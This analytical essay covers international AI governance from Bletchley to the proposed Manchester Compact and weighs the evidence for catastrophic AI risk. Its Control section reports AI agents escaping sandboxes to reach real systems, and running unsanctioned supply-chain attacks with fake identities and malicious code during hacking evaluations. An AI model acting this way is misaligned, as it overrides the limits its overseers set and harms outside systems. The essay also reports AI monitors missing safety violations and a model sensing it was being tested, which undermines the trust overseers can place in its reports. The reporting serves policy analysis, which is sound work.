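Planning laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so in the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against about 7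 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This trial is the best evidence against the biological part of the claim because it measured hands-on work. But so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a modest benefit, and its results don't cover trained biologists. The models used are also more than a year old.

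In the more recent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026), which studies biological threats, describes what it found during about three weeks of access to the model before its release in November. Its testers found the model "highly capable" on biology questions but did not find a distinct step up from earlier models. They were more troubled that an early version rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening when its filters were off. Developers run these filters separately, in addition to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full protection had refused throughout.

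Outside testing worked here as planned in the 2023 agreement, but the episode also shows that a developer can miss a flaw in its own safeguards shortly before a launch.

### Disinformation

At Bletchley, several delegates expected AI to interfere with elections in the near future. Large experiments have since confirmed that models can change political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to these conversations, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

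In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-generated content from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI, and that false stories spread mainly because an audience wants to believe them.

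Their sample covers only cases that someone noticed, and models have improved since. Even so, disinformation is the declaration's weakest example of a source of catastrophe. A lost election or a slow loss of trust can do great damage, but it is hard to see how either would lead to mass death unless the disinformation sets off something else, such as a war.

### Control

No one has lost control of AI on a large scale since 2023, but AI agents have repeatedly left the isolated computer environments, or sandboxes, where developers test them.

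In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during an internal hacking test. The incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI cited it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* as one of two reasons to tighten its controls. The other was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

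A month later it happened again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the new defences had proved insufficient and a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

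The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to accounts of incidents similar to OpenAI's at Anthropic, at Meta and in the institute's own testing. People had asked the AI systems only to complete a hacking evaluation, but the systems attacked real targets outside it. These attacks look more like attempts to pass the evaluation than a bid for power, but they are still an alignment failure of the type that officials described before Bletchley.

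To find out how often this might happen, the institute's researchers put GPT-6 Astra through hacking evaluations in which another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra went beyond its instructions in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, for example by creating fake identities and inserting malicious code into simulated software projects. The two older OpenAI models tested did such things less often. The researchers had again turned off the filters that would normally block this behaviour.

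### The institute's letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026 the British government published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026). In it the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

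De Zoete and Burnikell were most concerned about AI that builds AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If better models do more of the research that produces even better models, progress could speed up while people understand less and less of it. The extreme case, with no human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and that progress could also slow down.

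One possible remedy is to have AI systems check each other's work, but the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were discouraging. When asked to review records of AI behaviour that contained known safety violations, the model missed them in 19 per cent of cases. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also read the written reasoning behind the behaviour. In 85 per cent of runs the model suspected that it was being tested, which makes even its good results harder to trust.

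De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people learn to supervise it, which could cause serious harm. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this. Their letter is based on three years of testing and gives a far more specific reason for worry than the declaration did, but neither document estimates how likely the harm is. Burnham responded to the letter by proposing the Manchester Compact, an agreement on human control of AI.

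### The case that catastrophe is unlikely

Narayanan, a senior adviser on Bengio's interim report, set out the best-known sceptical case with Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise their work around it. An AI model can improve in months, but hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they argue that this leaves time to notice and fix problems.

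They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little damage if nobody gives it access to weapons, money or infrastructure, and engineers have long experience of limiting what unreliable components can do. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

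Much of the evidence fits this view. Novices with AI models did no better overall at the laboratory tasks than novices with a web browser, and fake videos did not overwhelm the 2024 elections. The attack on the pensions ministry interrupted services, and OpenAI stopped its own models twice. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers each directed about half a day of work by AI agents for every day of their own, and by the autumn that had risen to almost six days, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's account of the institute's letter. The escapes also happened in the laboratory, before any cautious hospital or bank could refuse the product. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*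 (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

The same incidents make it harder to separate capability from power. OpenAI did not give its model access to outside systems, and the model obtained it anyway. That access was modest, far short of control of a power grid or an army. But the sceptics' case depends on developers being able to withhold access from systems that are getting better at breaking into computers.

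It also depends on people learning from small failures before a large one. After the Hugging Face incident, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers in a published letter whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. The House of Lords Library notes that great uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control makes policy difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as a reason to build defences that work in many possible futures, which is sensible whatever the odds. That can be hard to do, as OpenAI found when its first set of repairs lasted about a month.

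## What later summits kept and dropped, from Seoul to the plan for Manchester

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Evidence of dangerous AI abilities grew over that period, but by the New Delhi summit the main text barely mentioned frontier risks. None of the texts in the table contains the word "catastrophic".

| Text | Severe risk | Loss of control | Who agreed | Main commitment |
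|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | No | No | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes, as evading human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Yes | No | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework before Paris |
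| Paris statement | No | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and the UK | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
| New Delhi declaration | No | No | 87 countries, including the US and China, the EU and a UN fund | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |

### Seoul: ministers went further than leaders

Only ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' text at Seoul: the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Clifford had seen a "thick" layer of agreement among roughly this group. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals and mentioned only a "broad range of risks", according to the texts collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In an annex, they said they aimed to link their safety institutes in an international network.

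Ministers from a larger group met the next day and were much more specific. They recognised that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" in two ways. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It might also have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only "unintended issues of control". The word "propensity" was a useful addition because testing what a model can do doesn't show what it tends to do unprompted.

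China was not among the 27 countries that joined this agreement, although its officials attended in person and took part in the ministers' discussion of safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also noted that China took part in the meetings but stayed out of the agreement. Ritchie and colleagues point out that China had not ruled out joining later texts. Brazil and Ireland, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, were also absent from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

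The ministers' wording in May 2024 is close to the line about power-seeking AI that negotiators removed from the Bletchley draft in October 2023. China's absence from the later text is weak evidence that it had insisted on the removal, and British officials had their own doubts about the line.

The ministers also planned to fill the largest gap in the declaration by working with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe unless someone reduces it. They hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. Donelan explained that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the level at which risks become severe. Only the companies produced thresholds. The Paris statement contains none and does not mention the plan to develop them.

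### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating at what level it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). Miotti and Wasil had wanted a rule of this kind from governments. The companies instead adopted it voluntarily, and could choose their own thresholds and revise them later if they explained why.

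More companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before Paris, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the total had reached 20 by November 2025, but eight companies had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Bengio's team noted in an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that more than half of the companies with frameworks had announced them only in 2025.

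Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, under which the company applies certain protections if a model shows a certain ability. Anthropic, for instance, requires stricter security and deployment standards once a model substantially increases "catastrophic misuse risk", according to the comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nvidia gives each model a risk score from one to five, and an independent committee must approve the assessment of any model that scores five.

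The companies have come close to a common threshold for biological risk, something governments failed to write. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes the companies' published thresholds as slight variations on one test. The test is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. This is more precise than anything governments agreed to at Bletchley, although the developer still decides how much help is significant.

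The frameworks are weaker on what a company will do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave twelve of them low scores on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but vague promises are still a problem because nobody can enforce them.

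OpenAI's pause of August 2026 is the best evidence that a framework can change behaviour, since the company acted partly on signs that a model might reach the "Critical" level of its own framework. The Seoul summit deserves only some of the credit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before it, and the Seoul commitments drew on them.

### Paris: from safety to action

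France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The organisers wanted to explain AI to the public "in a shift from science fiction to reality", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They had consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. They reported that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in how it was designed and governed. They also planned to showcase 50 projects that used AI in the public interest.

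India co-chaired the summit. Before it, officials from the two countries led a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Singh and Verdier explain in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and took a "broad lens", from technical standards and safety frameworks to ethics guidelines. António Guterres, secretary-general of the United Nations, put the argument for this breadth plainly when he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Most countries will never train a frontier model, but their governments have good reason to ask whether they will be able to use one, how it will affect their workers and who will profit from it.

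That is a strong case for holding such a summit, but not for dropping frontier risks from it. The most extreme risks had no forum before Bletchley, and the summit series was supposed to provide one. When the French and Indian hosts filled their summits with access, energy and employment, there was no other meeting for discussing frontier risks.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the list of supporters, does not use the term "frontier AI". Its supporters called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on safety, noted the resulting voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". Of the declaration's three examples of special concern, only disinformation, the weakest, appears in the statement.

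China agreed to the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American reasons are clearest in Vice-President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. He also criticised European rules and cautioned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. British officials had almost the opposite complaint, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security.

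The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vance objected to the restraints that safety talk might bring. Britain said there was too little about danger in the text, and its renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in the same month fits that explanation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lumps the two refusals together in describing a retreat from governance.

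### New Delhi: agreement without risk

The third summit after Bletchley, held in New Delhi, attracted by far the most support. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in this declaration. Its supporters came closest to the concerns of 2023 when they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and in the same sentence they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. Governments took note of several non-binding initiatives, including a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses and guidelines on retraining workers.

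In Seoul, companies agreed to say when they would hold back a dangerous model. In New Delhi, participating companies made new promises, including one to help gather evidence on how AI affects "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. Governments will need that evidence, but it doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

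Negotiators at Bletchley kept 28 countries together by leaving catastrophe undefined, and those in New Delhi won the support of three times as many by not mentioning catastrophe at all. The New Delhi text also left out the word "risk", which made it easier for the Trump administration to return, although a country could endorse the text for many other reasons, including courtesy to the host.

### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

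In September 2026 the argument continued at the G20, the group of major economies, which the United States chaired that year. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* reports that American officials asked members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Ministers meeting in North Carolina then unanimously agreed to the Carolina Principles, which are light-touch, non-binding guidelines. China and Russia backed them, and Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* lists Britain among the participants. Forkast reports that G20 leaders were due to review the principles at their Miami summit in December.

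Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters there that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm" (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). This contradicts the reasoning behind the Bletchley Declaration, which rests on potential harm. Waiting for actual harm makes sense for most products, but not when the harm cannot be undone. Huang's position was also harder to defend after an OpenAI model broke into outside systems that summer.

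### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Three weeks later, Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. He presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He made the case at the United Nations the same week and also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejected global rules (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

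Burnham gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November, the day the government published the AI Security Institute's letter. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
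- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Loss of control and misuse, the two subjects of the Bletchley summit, are back on this list. The second and third guardrails would go beyond the declaration, which only encouraged developers to be open and affirmed their responsibility for testing. The announcement does not mention catastrophe, although Burnham told MPs that AI could tip into "a technology that creates significant harm".

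The first guardrail is the hardest to meet. Burnham's own institute had just told him that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Making that guarantee a condition for release would amount to a ban on the strongest models, but if the Compact only sets it as an aim, every government can accept it without changing what it does. The institute promised to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, and those should show whether Burnham intends a condition or an aim.

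Leaders would agree to the Compact at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Reaching an agreement in a year would be quick for diplomacy, but slow compared with the growth in AI hacking abilities that the institute has found.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that British ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Labour promised binding rules when it was in opposition. Without such rules of its own, the government will find it harder to ask other countries to adopt them.

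### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, calls the result he wants a "coalition of the willing". The comparison with Brown makes the plan look more promising than it is, because Brown's colleagues had just watched their banks fail, while Burnham is asking leaders to act before a comparable disaster. A coalition of the willing could also leave out the two countries with the strongest AI developers, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both.

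President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind China. That leaves Burnham some room to pursue the independent checks he proposes. The United States demanded at the G20 that there be no new institutions, but existing bodies such as the AI Security Institute could carry out the checks. The institute's American equivalent, however, has only about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget.

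China's position is harder to read. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* attributes its support for the Carolina Principles to "tactical pragmatism" more than shared philosophy. Chinese institutions have continued to discuss loss of control. Yi Zeng, who sat on the first panel of the International AI Safety Report, led a study with Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese government proposals as addressing the "risks of technological loss of control" and calls for a global system centred on the UN. It is not a government statement, but it suggests that Beijing may object less to the content of a Compact than to the G20 hosting it. The UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according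 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Direct talks between the US and China may be more promising. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting them to shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and leaving out export controls. A meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts, a mismatch that would at least be easy to fix.

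### The Dumfries House principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes leaders from both sides of the Atlantic, published ten principles for the responsible development of AI. The principles came from a meeting that King Charles hosted in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. Participants from companies, government and universities worked on them in confidential discussions. The participants agreed that developers must address "potential existential risks" and that humans must always remain in control because the "stakes are ultimate", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

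This language is stronger than what governments used at Bletchley, and close to what campaigners had wanted from them. Representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended the launch, three months after Nvidia's chief executive had told governments to leave hypothetical harms alone. But attending is a smaller commitment than signing, and nobody has announced a way to check whether companies follow the principles. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to publish a document that outsiders could criticise.

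### Abandoned, or moved elsewhere?

Before Burnham's speech, a reader who followed only the summits could reasonably have concluded that governments had abandoned the claim that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The shared thresholds promised in Seoul never appeared. China Focus reports that the network of safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, months after the American institute had done the same.

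But the claim was becoming more precise elsewhere. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, and it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which was a voluntary commitment in Seoul. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires participating developers to assess risks including loss of control. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

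The second reading is therefore more accurate for the United States and Europe, where the warning has acquired definitions and some legal force. It is much less accurate internationally. China did not join the ministers in Seoul who named severe risks, and the next two summit agreements it signed, in Paris and New Delhi, did not mention them.
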